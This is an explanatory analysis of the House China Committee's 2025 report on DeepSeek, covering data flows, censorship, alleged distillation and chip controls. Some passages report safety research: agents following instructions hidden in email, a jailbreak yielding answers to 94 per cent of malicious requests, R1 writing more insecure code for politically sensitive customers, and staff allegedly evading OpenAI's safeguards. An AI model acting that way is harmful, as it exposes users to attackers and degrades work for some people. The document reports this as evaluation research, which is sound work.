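# "DeepSeek Unmasked": the House China Committee's national security case against DeepSeek

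## The report and the argument it makes

On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) published "DeepSeek Unmasked", a 16-page report on the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek. The Committee argues that DeepSeek is "a profound threat to our nation's security" and asks Congress and the executive branch to tighten controls on advanced chips and keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government.

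### The Committee and the company

The House of Representatives created the Committee in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, which Mondaq's *What to Expect From the House Select Committee on China* took as a sign of rare agreement between the parties. The founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), allowed the Committee to investigate and make recommendations but not to act on bills. Its original mandate was to investigate the "status" of the Chinese Communist Party's progress and its competition with the United States. When the House renewed the Committee in January 2025, it changed the mandate to making recommendations on "countering" the Party's threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The Committee therefore studied DeepSeek under a mandate that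 assumes a Chinese threat.

The House Select Committee on the CCP can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents, but another committee or an agency has to carry out anything it proposes. Its *Rules of the Select Committee* require a majority vote at a meeting for formal reports and allow members to attach dissenting views. "DeepSeek Unmasked" contains no vote tally and no separate views. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, released it together.

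DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was acquiring thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021 and started DeepSeek as a side project in 2023, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model a few months earlier. According to Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) in *DeepSeek Debrief*, R1 was the first publicly released model to match the behaviour of OpenAI's. DeepSeek sold access to it at a very low price. The company also put its training costs at under $6 million, but CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* pointed out that this figure covers only a final training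 run. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent, reducing its market value by $589 billion. The shares regained about 9 per cent the next day.

In Washington, the timing of DeepSeek's release caused more concern than its price. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told a conference that her company had briefed senior officials before it released its first reasoning model, and had estimated its lead over competitors at four to six months. DeepSeek arrived five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, Claims Journal reported. NASA and the Navy told employees not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

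The Committee opens its executive summary with a bleaker estimate. An unnamed "U.S. AI Executive" complains that people in the industry claim an 18-month American lead when "it's closer to three months." The quotation has no footnote. Three months is not implausible, given OpenAI's estimate of four to six months. But the size of the lead depends on whether one compares public releases or the models that laboratories hold in private, and readers can't tell which the executive meant without knowing who spoke or about which models. The remark is not evidence for any of the four findings, but it gives readers a reason to think they matter.

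### The app, the weights and two terms of art

People use the name DeepSeek for two things that carry different risks. One is the company's chatbot app, on phones and the web. The app sends whatever users type to DeepSeek's servers, and the data is stored in China, according to the company's privacy policy (The Soufan Center, 2025). The other is the model's open weights, the numerical parameters that DeepSeek published for download. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 from those files without sending DeepSeek any data. But the company did not release its training data or full training code, so outsiders cannot tell from the release how it made the model or which chips it used.

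The Committee's finding about user data concerns the DeepSeek app, while its findings about copying and chips concern how the model was made. Whether the findings about copying and chips are true does not depend on whether anyone uses the app.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. This gives the second model some of the first's abilities at lower cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but the practice is disputed when the strong model belongs to a competitor whose terms of use forbid it, as OpenAI's do.

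Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022 and has since tightened them. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the limits in force at the time. Whether DeepSeek could lawfully have obtained a given chip therefore depends on the chip's type and when Nvidia shipped it.

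### Four findings and a conclusion

The Committee bases its conclusion on four findings, which it states with very different degrees of confidence. Where the body of the report differs from the executive summary, it is usually more cautious.

| Finding | Executive summary | Body of the report |
|---|---|---|
| User data | DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company | "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed" (on the link to that company, China Mobile) |
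| Censorship | DeepSeek "covertly manipulates the results it presents" | "It has been reported that" the chatbot alters or suppresses answers |
| Copying | "highly likely" that it used "unlawful model distillation techniques" | Heading: "Potential Unauthorized Distillation"; text: DeepSeek personnel "infiltrated U.S. AI models" |
| Chips | The model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly utilizes" tens of thousands now under restriction | An analyst firm "has estimated" at least 60,000 chips |

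The body's account of copying is softer than the summary's in some ways and harder in others. The summary calls the copying "stealing", while the body calls it a violation of "terms of service". The body's heading also calls the distillation "potential", yet two paragraphs later the Committee describes the use of aliases and disguised payments as fact. The word "currently" in the fourth finding matters because DeepSeek may have bought the restricted chips before the restrictions applied.

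The report uses these findings to support two claims, that the app endangers the people who use it and that DeepSeek's methods erode the American lead in AI. The findings do not depend on one another, and a reader could accept either claim and doubt the other. In the Committee's account, Chinese law connects the app to Beijing by compelling companies to share data with the authorities and requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". If that account of the law is right, DeepSeek would have to comply even if it were not state-owned and did not want to cooperate.

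The recommendations come in two groups. The first contains ten proposals, mostly for stricter export controls, and ends with a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. The second would have agencies prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. The two groups are slightly in tension, because the first is based on the view that DeepSeek's success came largely from American chips and American model outputs, while the second starts by admitting that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite US efforts. CyberScoop interpreted them as advice to tighten controls while planning for their failure. Those aims are consistent if controls slow a rival without stopping it.

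### What a reader can check

Most of the 43 footnotes cite public sources. Security companies published the research behind much of the first finding, and a software-testing firm posted the questions behind the censorship figure. The Chinese statutes and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies are online. The Committee relies on the press, chiefly Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, for its account of smuggling and the investigations into it. A reader can confirm that the newspapers reported these things, but that does not confirm that they happened. The chip count, which the Committee labels as an estimate, comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter post that the analyst firm SemiAnalysis published for paying subscribers.

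Three footnotes cite documents "on file" with the Committee. Two of them refer to Chinese corporate filings, and withholding these matters little because Chinese registries are open to search and others have published the same entries. The third is a letter from OpenAI, and only one quoted passage of it is public. The Committee also cites unnamed "U.S. industry leaders" who expressed "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled American models. It gives no footnote for its most specific allegations, that DeepSeek staff bought dozens of accounts under aliases and paid through a network of international banking channels.

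So most of the evidence that outsiders cannot examine is in the third finding, where the accusation is most serious and the known source, OpenAI, competes with DeepSeek. The executive summary also claims, with even less support, that accounts affiliated with China amplified the model's release on social media. It credits research by the firm Graphika, but no footnote identifies that research, and the body of the report doesn't mention the subject again.

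### Who owns DeepSeek, and what the state has to do with it

The Committee devotes a page to ownership before presenting its findings. A partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en Enterprise Management Consulting held 99 per cent of DeepSeek, and Liang controlled the company through his majority stake in that partnership. Exovera (2025) published matching registry data, with the remaining 1 per cent in Liang's own name. This part of the report is solid, and it shows that a private individual controlled DeepSeek.

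The money also came from a private source. The Committee reports $420 million in initial funding from High-Flyer and shared use of the fund's Firefly supercomputer, with its 10,000 A100 chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, a think-tank article that the Committee cites elsewhere, says only that the investment "may have totaled" 3 billion yuan, or about $410 million. In the Committee's footnote, the translated headline of a Chinese news story names Ubiquant, a different trading firm, instead of High-Flyer. These resources show that DeepSeek did not run on a small budget, but they are not evidence of state backing.

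For that, the Committee turns to looser ties, which it calls "significant". DeepSeek operates in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a subsidised development zone that the Committee describes as guided by "Xi Jinping Thought". The main source is *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025), an article by a China analyst who found the phrase in Hangzhou's five-year plan for its AI industry. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* describes city vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan a year in total (about $34 million) that reimburse model developers for computing power, but the Committee offers no evidence that DeepSeek claimed any. DeepSeek's address in the corridor shows that local officials wanted companies like it, but is little evidence of who gives it orders.

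The evidence is weaker for Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba. According to the Committee, China's science ministry described the lab as the "core soul" of building "national strategic scientific and technological capabilities". In Brazil's article, the ministry called the lab the core soul of the *corridor*, and the lab used the second phrase to describe its own aims. Combining the two phrases makes it appear that the ministry credited a regional institute with a national mission. Brazil also doesn't report any contract or joint project between the lab and DeepSeek.

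The Committee also writes that Liang "studied under Xiang Zhiyu", whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems. Brazil himself writes only that Liang "appears" to have done so at Zhejiang University, and adds that most of Xiang's work is civilian, such as research on pedestrian detection and traffic lights. The earliest joint paper he found, from 2011, is about a camera that tracks a moving target. The connection is almost worthless as evidence of who controls an AI company founded twelve years later.

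Oddly, the Committee left out stronger evidence of DeepSeek's ties to the state. The Jamestown article reports that Liang attended a consultative meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, and that DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty main drafters of a national data security standard, both direct contacts with the state. Even so, the article calls the role of official support "debatable" and finds no evidence for online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed the company.

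The state's position has since changed. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek held its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from Liang himself. Other investors paid into a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes. Only the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. It contributed about 980 million yuan to a company valued at around 400 billion.

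A second round, worth 105.5 billion yuan, followed in October. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of it, compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. One of them was China Mobile, the military-listed company in the Committee's first finding. It put in around 7.7 per cent of the round through a vehicle that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, according to registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Its indirect stake is therefore roughly 1.3 per cent. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that these investors have no votes either.

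Liang still runs DeepSeek, but the Committee's claim that Chinese state interests have a significant connection to the company is much easier to defend in December 2026 than when it was made. Procurement records showing the Chinese military adopting DeepSeek's models also support the claim.

### Two press releases

Moolenaar's and Krishnamoorthi's staffs each announced the report on the day it appeared. The Republican announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), drops the report's "highly likely" and states that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The same sentence in the Democratic announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), reads "was likely trained".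 Only the Republicans quote Moolenaar calling DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" and accuse Nvidia of "Corporate Complicity" for designing a chip to fit the rules. They date that redesign to after the October 2023 restrictions, whereas the report places it around the original 2022 controls.

The two offices' press releases also overstate other points in the same ways. Both say that DeepSeek sends data "to the Chinese Communist Party", whereas the Committee found that it sends data to China. Both call the company "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought", a description the report uses for the Hangzhou corridor. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek could use across its operations, but both releases describe a model "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". Both also misspell Liang's name as "Lian Wenfang".

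## User data and censorship

The Committee's first two findings, on user data and censorship, concern DeepSeek's users. The argument about data has four premises: DeepSeek stores user data in China, Chinese law can force the company to hand it over, the website's login page contains code connected to China Mobile, and the iPhone app sends some data unencrypted. All four are true as stated here, but they don't establish the Committee's conclusion that the app is a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

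### Storage in China and the duty to cooperate

DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China. According to the Committee, the company collects chat histories, device details and "even the way a person types".

The Committee cites four Chinese statutes for its legal premise without quoting them. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, although officials must first go through an approval procedure.

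American agencies can also compel American companies to hand over data, so DeepSeek is not unusual in having a legal duty to do so. But an American company can contest a demand in court, and several have done so publicly. A Chinese company has little prospect of refusing the security services, and foreigners would probably never hear of it if one tried.

Beijing could read Americans' chats with DeepSeek because they are stored in China and subject to Chinese law. That is a good reason to keep the app away from government work, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has read them. The Committee cites no case in which Chinese authorities obtained a user's data. Such requests would be secret, though, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that there haven't been any.

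### The China Mobile code

The link to a "Chinese military company" comes from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm that examined DeepSeek's website. *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reported Feroot's findings for the Associated Press. When a user logs in, the site downloads a heavily obfuscated script. Feroot deciphered it and concluded that it collects detailed information about the user's device, a common technique called fingerprinting. The script also contained links to China Mobile's authentication and identity management systems. Two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, confirmed the links for the Associated Press.

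None of the researchers saw any data reach China Mobile. They tested logins in North America and could not rule out transfers for other users. Reardon thought the code probably ran for some users or some login methods. One innocent explanation is that the code lets people with Chinese phone numbers log in through their carrier. That would fit the purpose of those systems, but DeepSeek did not answer Tau's questions. The researchers did not examine the phone app.

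The Committee concedes that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". Even this goes too far, since it implies that some transmission took place. In the next paragraph, it writes that by relying on China Mobile's infrastructure, DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls. Only a history of US sanctions on China Mobile separates the two statements, and it has no bearing on where DeepSeek's data goes.

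Later traffic measurements don't support the claim. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) decrypted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. DeepSeek's chats went to North American servers run by Cloudflare, an American company that relays web traffic. Its usage logs went to Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The researchers found China Mobile's network among the connections of Kimi, a rival chatbot, but not among DeepSeek's. These results don't contradict DeepSeek's privacy policy, because Cloudflare can pass traffic on to servers in China. They also don't fully answer Feroot, because the code it identified is part of the login step. China Mobile has since bought a small indirect stake in DeepSeek, but that doesn't show where login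 data went in 2025.

### Unencrypted data

NowSecure (2025), an American mobile security company, ran DeepSeek's iOS app on real iPhones and recorded its traffic. The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, including the phone's language setting, device details and an identifier used in later requests. Anyone on the network path could read or alter it. The developers had switched off App Transport Security, Apple's built-in safeguard against unencrypted connections, for the whole app. They also used an outdated cipher and wrote its key into the app's code. In *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025), the University of Waterloo's IT department said it had confirmed the lack of transport encryption.

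The Committee changes "some" to "much of its data". Yet the chat addresses in NowSecure's list all begin with "https", which indicates that prompts and answers were encrypted in transit. The exposed details are less sensitive, but NowSecure pointed out that someone who combines many of them can identify individuals, and can tell a student from a person on the network reserved for American emergency services.

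The app's design probably reflects carelessness rather than intent, though the Committee hints at a motive when it wonders "why such an application would be designed this way in the first place". A government that can order DeepSeek to hand over data doesn't need the app to leak it. DeepSeek had also left a database of more than a million log entries unsecured, including chat histories and secret keys, 9to5Mac reported. Pixel Envy's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek A.I. App for iOS* observed that NowSecure's most pressing concerns had little to do with the app's country of origin. Chinese intelligence could still benefit from the leaks. NowSecure noted that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American internet providers and could intercept such traffic.

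### What foreign regulators found

Better evidence came on 24 April 2025, eight days after the Committee published its report. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcengine. DeepSeek told the commission that it used Volcengine to improve security and the user interface, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent.

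The regulator established that users' prompts had reached Volcengine, a second Chinese company. None of the American tests had shown this. But Volcengine is a commercial supplier, and the regulator did not find that the Chinese state had received the prompts.

European regulators acted against DeepSeek without having to show that anyone had misused data. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after it replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. European law requires a company that sends personal data to China to show that the data will have equivalent protection there, and the commissioner found that DeepSeek had not shown this.

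None of these problems affects someone who runs the open weights on their own computers, because their prompts never reach DeepSeek. NowSecure suggested running the model that way or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. The privacy risk then depends on who runs the computers. The Committee's data finding therefore supports restricting the app, as the bans on government devices do, much more than it supports restricting the model.

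### The 85 per cent figure

The Committee's only figure on censorship is that the DeepSeek chatbot "alters or suppresses" 85 per cent of its responses on topics the Party considers sensitive. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes how his software-testing company, Promptfoo, arrived at this figure. Promptfoo wrote questions on subjects it expected the Party to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and Xi Jinping, and generated more from these, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic.

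Promptfoo then sent the prompts to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. R1 skipped its usual written reasoning when it gave a stock political reply, so Promptfoo counted a prompt as censored if no reasoning appeared. This happened with 1,156 prompts, or 85 per cent.

The percentage applies to a list that Promptfoo compiled because it expected censorship, so it doesn't measure how often DeepSeek censors ordinary conversations. The report's wording is consistent with that limit, but the Committee's press release applies the figure to DeepSeek's "responses" in general. Taiwan News then reported that DeepSeek suppresses "more than 85% of Taiwan-related content". The report makes a smaller mistake by attributing the result to the chatbot, when Promptfoo had tested the model outside the app.

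A more serious problem is that many of the prompts ask for help that other models would also refuse. One asks how to bypass media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of 1,156 prompts that appears to be Promptfoo's. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, and Naseh and colleagues concluded that a large fraction were harmful in themselves and merely had a Chinese setting. R1's replies were also inconsistent. In *The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a news site's retest, R1 gave a detailed answer to a prompt that had received a stock refusal in Promptfoo's test.

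Naseh and colleagues then built a fairer test. They drew topics from articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts. R1 answered 97 per cent of these with a stock pro-government statement and refused the rest. Because they selected the prompts for being censored, the collection doesn't yield a censorship rate either. But it does show that R1 suppresses harmless political questions that American models treat as safe, which is the point that matters for the Committee.

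### The filter and the weights

The Committee is right that DeepSeek's censorship "operates on two levels". One is a separate software filter on DeepSeek's servers that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The other is the model's trained behaviour, which stays in the weights when someone downloads them.

The Committee's claim that filtering erases responses "before they even appear" is only sometimes true. When Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's app about Tiananmen Square, the app typed out an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and suggested talking about something else. Ablove and colleagues asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions, five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek's filter blocked 28 of the questions at least once in English and 30 in each form of Chinese. In 62 per cent of its blocks, the model had already begun to answer. Baidu's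 chatbot blocked 59 questions in English, and ByteDance's blocked three.

Developers who pay to use DeepSeek's models online also encounter a filter, sometimes on ordinary business questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the revenue and business of Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Such refusals were rare, with 18 in 23,736 attempts across eight models from Chinese providers.

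Naseh and colleagues confirmed that running R1 locally removes the filter but not the censorship trained into the model. They also found a way of prompting the local model that bypassed this censorship in about 98 per cent of cases, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that edited the weights to remove it while largely preserving the model's performance. Webster speculated that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum" to satisfy the authorities. This is hard to reconcile with the Committee's claim of "a calculated effort to expand the PRC's control over global information", and the Committee offers no evidence of intent.

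The Committee's word "covertly" also poorly describes deleted answers and paragraphs of party slogans, which users can hardly miss, even if DeepSeek doesn't explain the reason. The word suits errors and omissions in ordinary-looking answers much better. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton put 145 political questions to four Chinese and five American models, according to *Inside the Black Box* (2026), a news summary of their study. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was 22 per cent, while no American model exceeded 10 per cent. CEIAS, a think tank, cites another study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

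### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or harm national security. Earlier rules on synthetic content require companies to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and describe their security monitoring and emergency plans. According to Ablove and colleagues, the authorities reportedly ordered two AI sites to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements. Training alone does not reliably stop a model from producing banned text, so companies have a reason to add a filter.

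But under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The law explains why DeepSeek built a censored model, but it doesn't clearly require the company to give Americans the same one. Ablove and colleagues checked the service from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same questions blocked at the input stage. DeepSeek may have found one version cheaper to run, or politically safer. The effect on American users is the same either way, but the Committee presents the censorship as a legal requirement when it may partly be a business decision.

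The Committee also claims that Chinese rules on "controllability" let authorities "modify AI behavior as needed". It cites measures on ethics reviews in science and technology, but requiring research to be submitted for review is very different from letting authorities rewrite a company's model.

### Later measurements of censorship

In September 2025, after the Committee published its report, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the test consisted of 190 open questions.

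The underlying percentages are low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched misleading narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the result.

Other versions did worse. In December 2025 CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested, but warns against comparing these scores with September's. China Media Project (2025) also found that censorship increased from one model to the next. V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent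 of the project's questions in Chinese and the original R1 to 30 per cent, while R1-0528 relied more on stock replies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers only the newer model's capability and cost.

Academic tests from 2026 produced much larger numbers because they counted refusals instead of propaganda. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3 per cent of English prompts about China and 11.1 per cent of those about foreign subjects, the widest gap among the four Chinese models tested. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily models comply with political claims that people might use in influence campaigns. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of benign claims but 18 per cent of those critical of China, and V4 Pro's compliance fell by 55 percentage points. Compliance fell by less than ten points for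 ten of the 19 models tested.

American models are also subject to Chinese influence. Fortune (2026) reported that training data that Western developers may use includes Chinese state media, though researchers had no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated American models. Still, DeepSeek does worse than American models on every measure in these comparisons, so that part of the second finding has held up well.

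### Weaker safeguards and less secure code

CAISI also tested whether agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, would follow instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agents read, such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to do so than those based on leading American models, according to NIST. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These weaknesses are evidence of poor safety training rather than interference by Beijing, and because they are in the weights, people who use the model outside DeepSeek's app still face them.

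CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) connects security with politics more directly by testing R1's programming. The American security company ran the raw R1 weights on 50 coding tasks, pairing each task with 121 descriptions of the customer. Some descriptions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times and had another AI model grade the code. The grader was 91 per cent accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

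With no such description, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable, close to the 16 per cent that Lawfare quotes for a Western open-source model. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike's headline rounds up to "up to 50%". Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more insecure programs than the baseline would predict. Picking one striking result out of 121 also tends to exaggerate the effect, although CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several of the sensitive groups.

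R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, often after planning a full solution in its reasoning. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to produce insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training R1 to follow the Party's line taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. If that is right, Chinese content rules can make the model less reliable at non-political work, even for people who run it on their own machines.

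## Copied models and restricted chips

The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models is stronger than it was in April 2025, although most of the new evidence concerns models released after R1. The evidence on chips supports less than the Committee implies, because DeepSeek could have legally bought five in six of the chips it is estimated to have.

### What OpenAI told the Committee

The most specific evidence of distillation is the passage the Committee quotes from OpenAI's letter. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs", the intermediate steps that its reasoning models largely hide from users. It added that they had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also said that R1's reasoning resembled that of its own models in structure and phrasing.

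OpenAI was well placed to know how DeepSeek's staff used its service, but it wrote only that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation. It did not claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The resemblance to ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT's writing is common on the web and any model trained on web pages absorbs some of it.

The claim about grading concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. If an OpenAI model grades those answers, its grades shape the new model even when none of its text enters the training data.

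The Committee alleges that paying customers lied about who they were, using aliases and disguised payments, though its word for this, "infiltrated", suggests hacking. The "high confidence" of the unnamed industry leaders it cites is hard to weigh because readers can't tell whether several companies saw the activity themselves or accepted OpenAI's account.

Microsoft provided some corroboration, though as a major investor in OpenAI it was not a neutral source. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface as early as 2024. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence when Fortune (2025) asked in January 2025, and the Committee published no account records.

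### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek answered in a peer-reviewed paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The team started with V3, its general-purpose model, and trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The team rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, for correct answers in the required format, and it learned to write long chains of reasoning without being shown worked examples. For R1, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, mostly from DeepSeek's own models.

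DeepSeek wrote that V3's original training data came from web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's output at that stage. It told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. The team also tried its method on an Alibaba model that predated OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the Alibaba model improved too. DeepSeek included this material in an expanded preprint in January 2026.

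One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he couldn't rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method worked well enough without them. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy OpenAI's reasoning, though it can't establish whether the company did so.

DeepSeek's denial also doesn't address the claim that employees used OpenAI's models to grade answers and filter data. DeepSeek said in the original preprint that it had gathered some of its starting examples by "directly prompting models", but it didn't name the models. In written testimony to the Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood asserted that a distillation attack had created R1 and cited DeepSeek's use of "external data", which need not have come from OpenAI.

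The two companies' accounts are therefore more compatible than they seem. DeepSeek's staff probably used OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI's terms prohibited, but R1 may still have acquired most of its reasoning ability through DeepSeek's own training.

### Was it unlawful?

The Committee calls the distillation "unlawful" in its executive summary but identifies no statute that DeepSeek broke. It relies on OpenAI's terms of use, which ban training competing models and automated data extraction. Four kinds of legal claim might apply.

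The most straightforward claim is breach of contract, a civil matter that few lawyers would call stealing. OpenAI would have to show that DeepSeek, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused OpenAI a loss. Collecting damages from a company in Hangzhou would be harder. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the American companies saw later distillation campaigns as "a contractual violation".

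Copyright is a poor fit. OpenAI would need to own protected expression that DeepSeek had copied, but American copyright law requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms assign its rights in the output to the customer. The argument would also be awkward for the industry because, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* noted, artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training on their work.

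For a trade secret claim, OpenAI would have to show it took reasonable steps to protect valuable information and that DeepSeek obtained it by improper means, such as deception. Ordinary answers aren't secret, because OpenAI sells them to the public, and the law allows people to learn from a product they obtained honestly. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade secret protection. Toner thought recreating a competitor's training data through distillation "could potentially" qualify.

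The main federal computer fraud law covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking the terms of use therefore probably isn't enough to violate the law. The case would be stronger if DeepSeek's staff had returned under false names after OpenAI blocked their access. Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, but they would have to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

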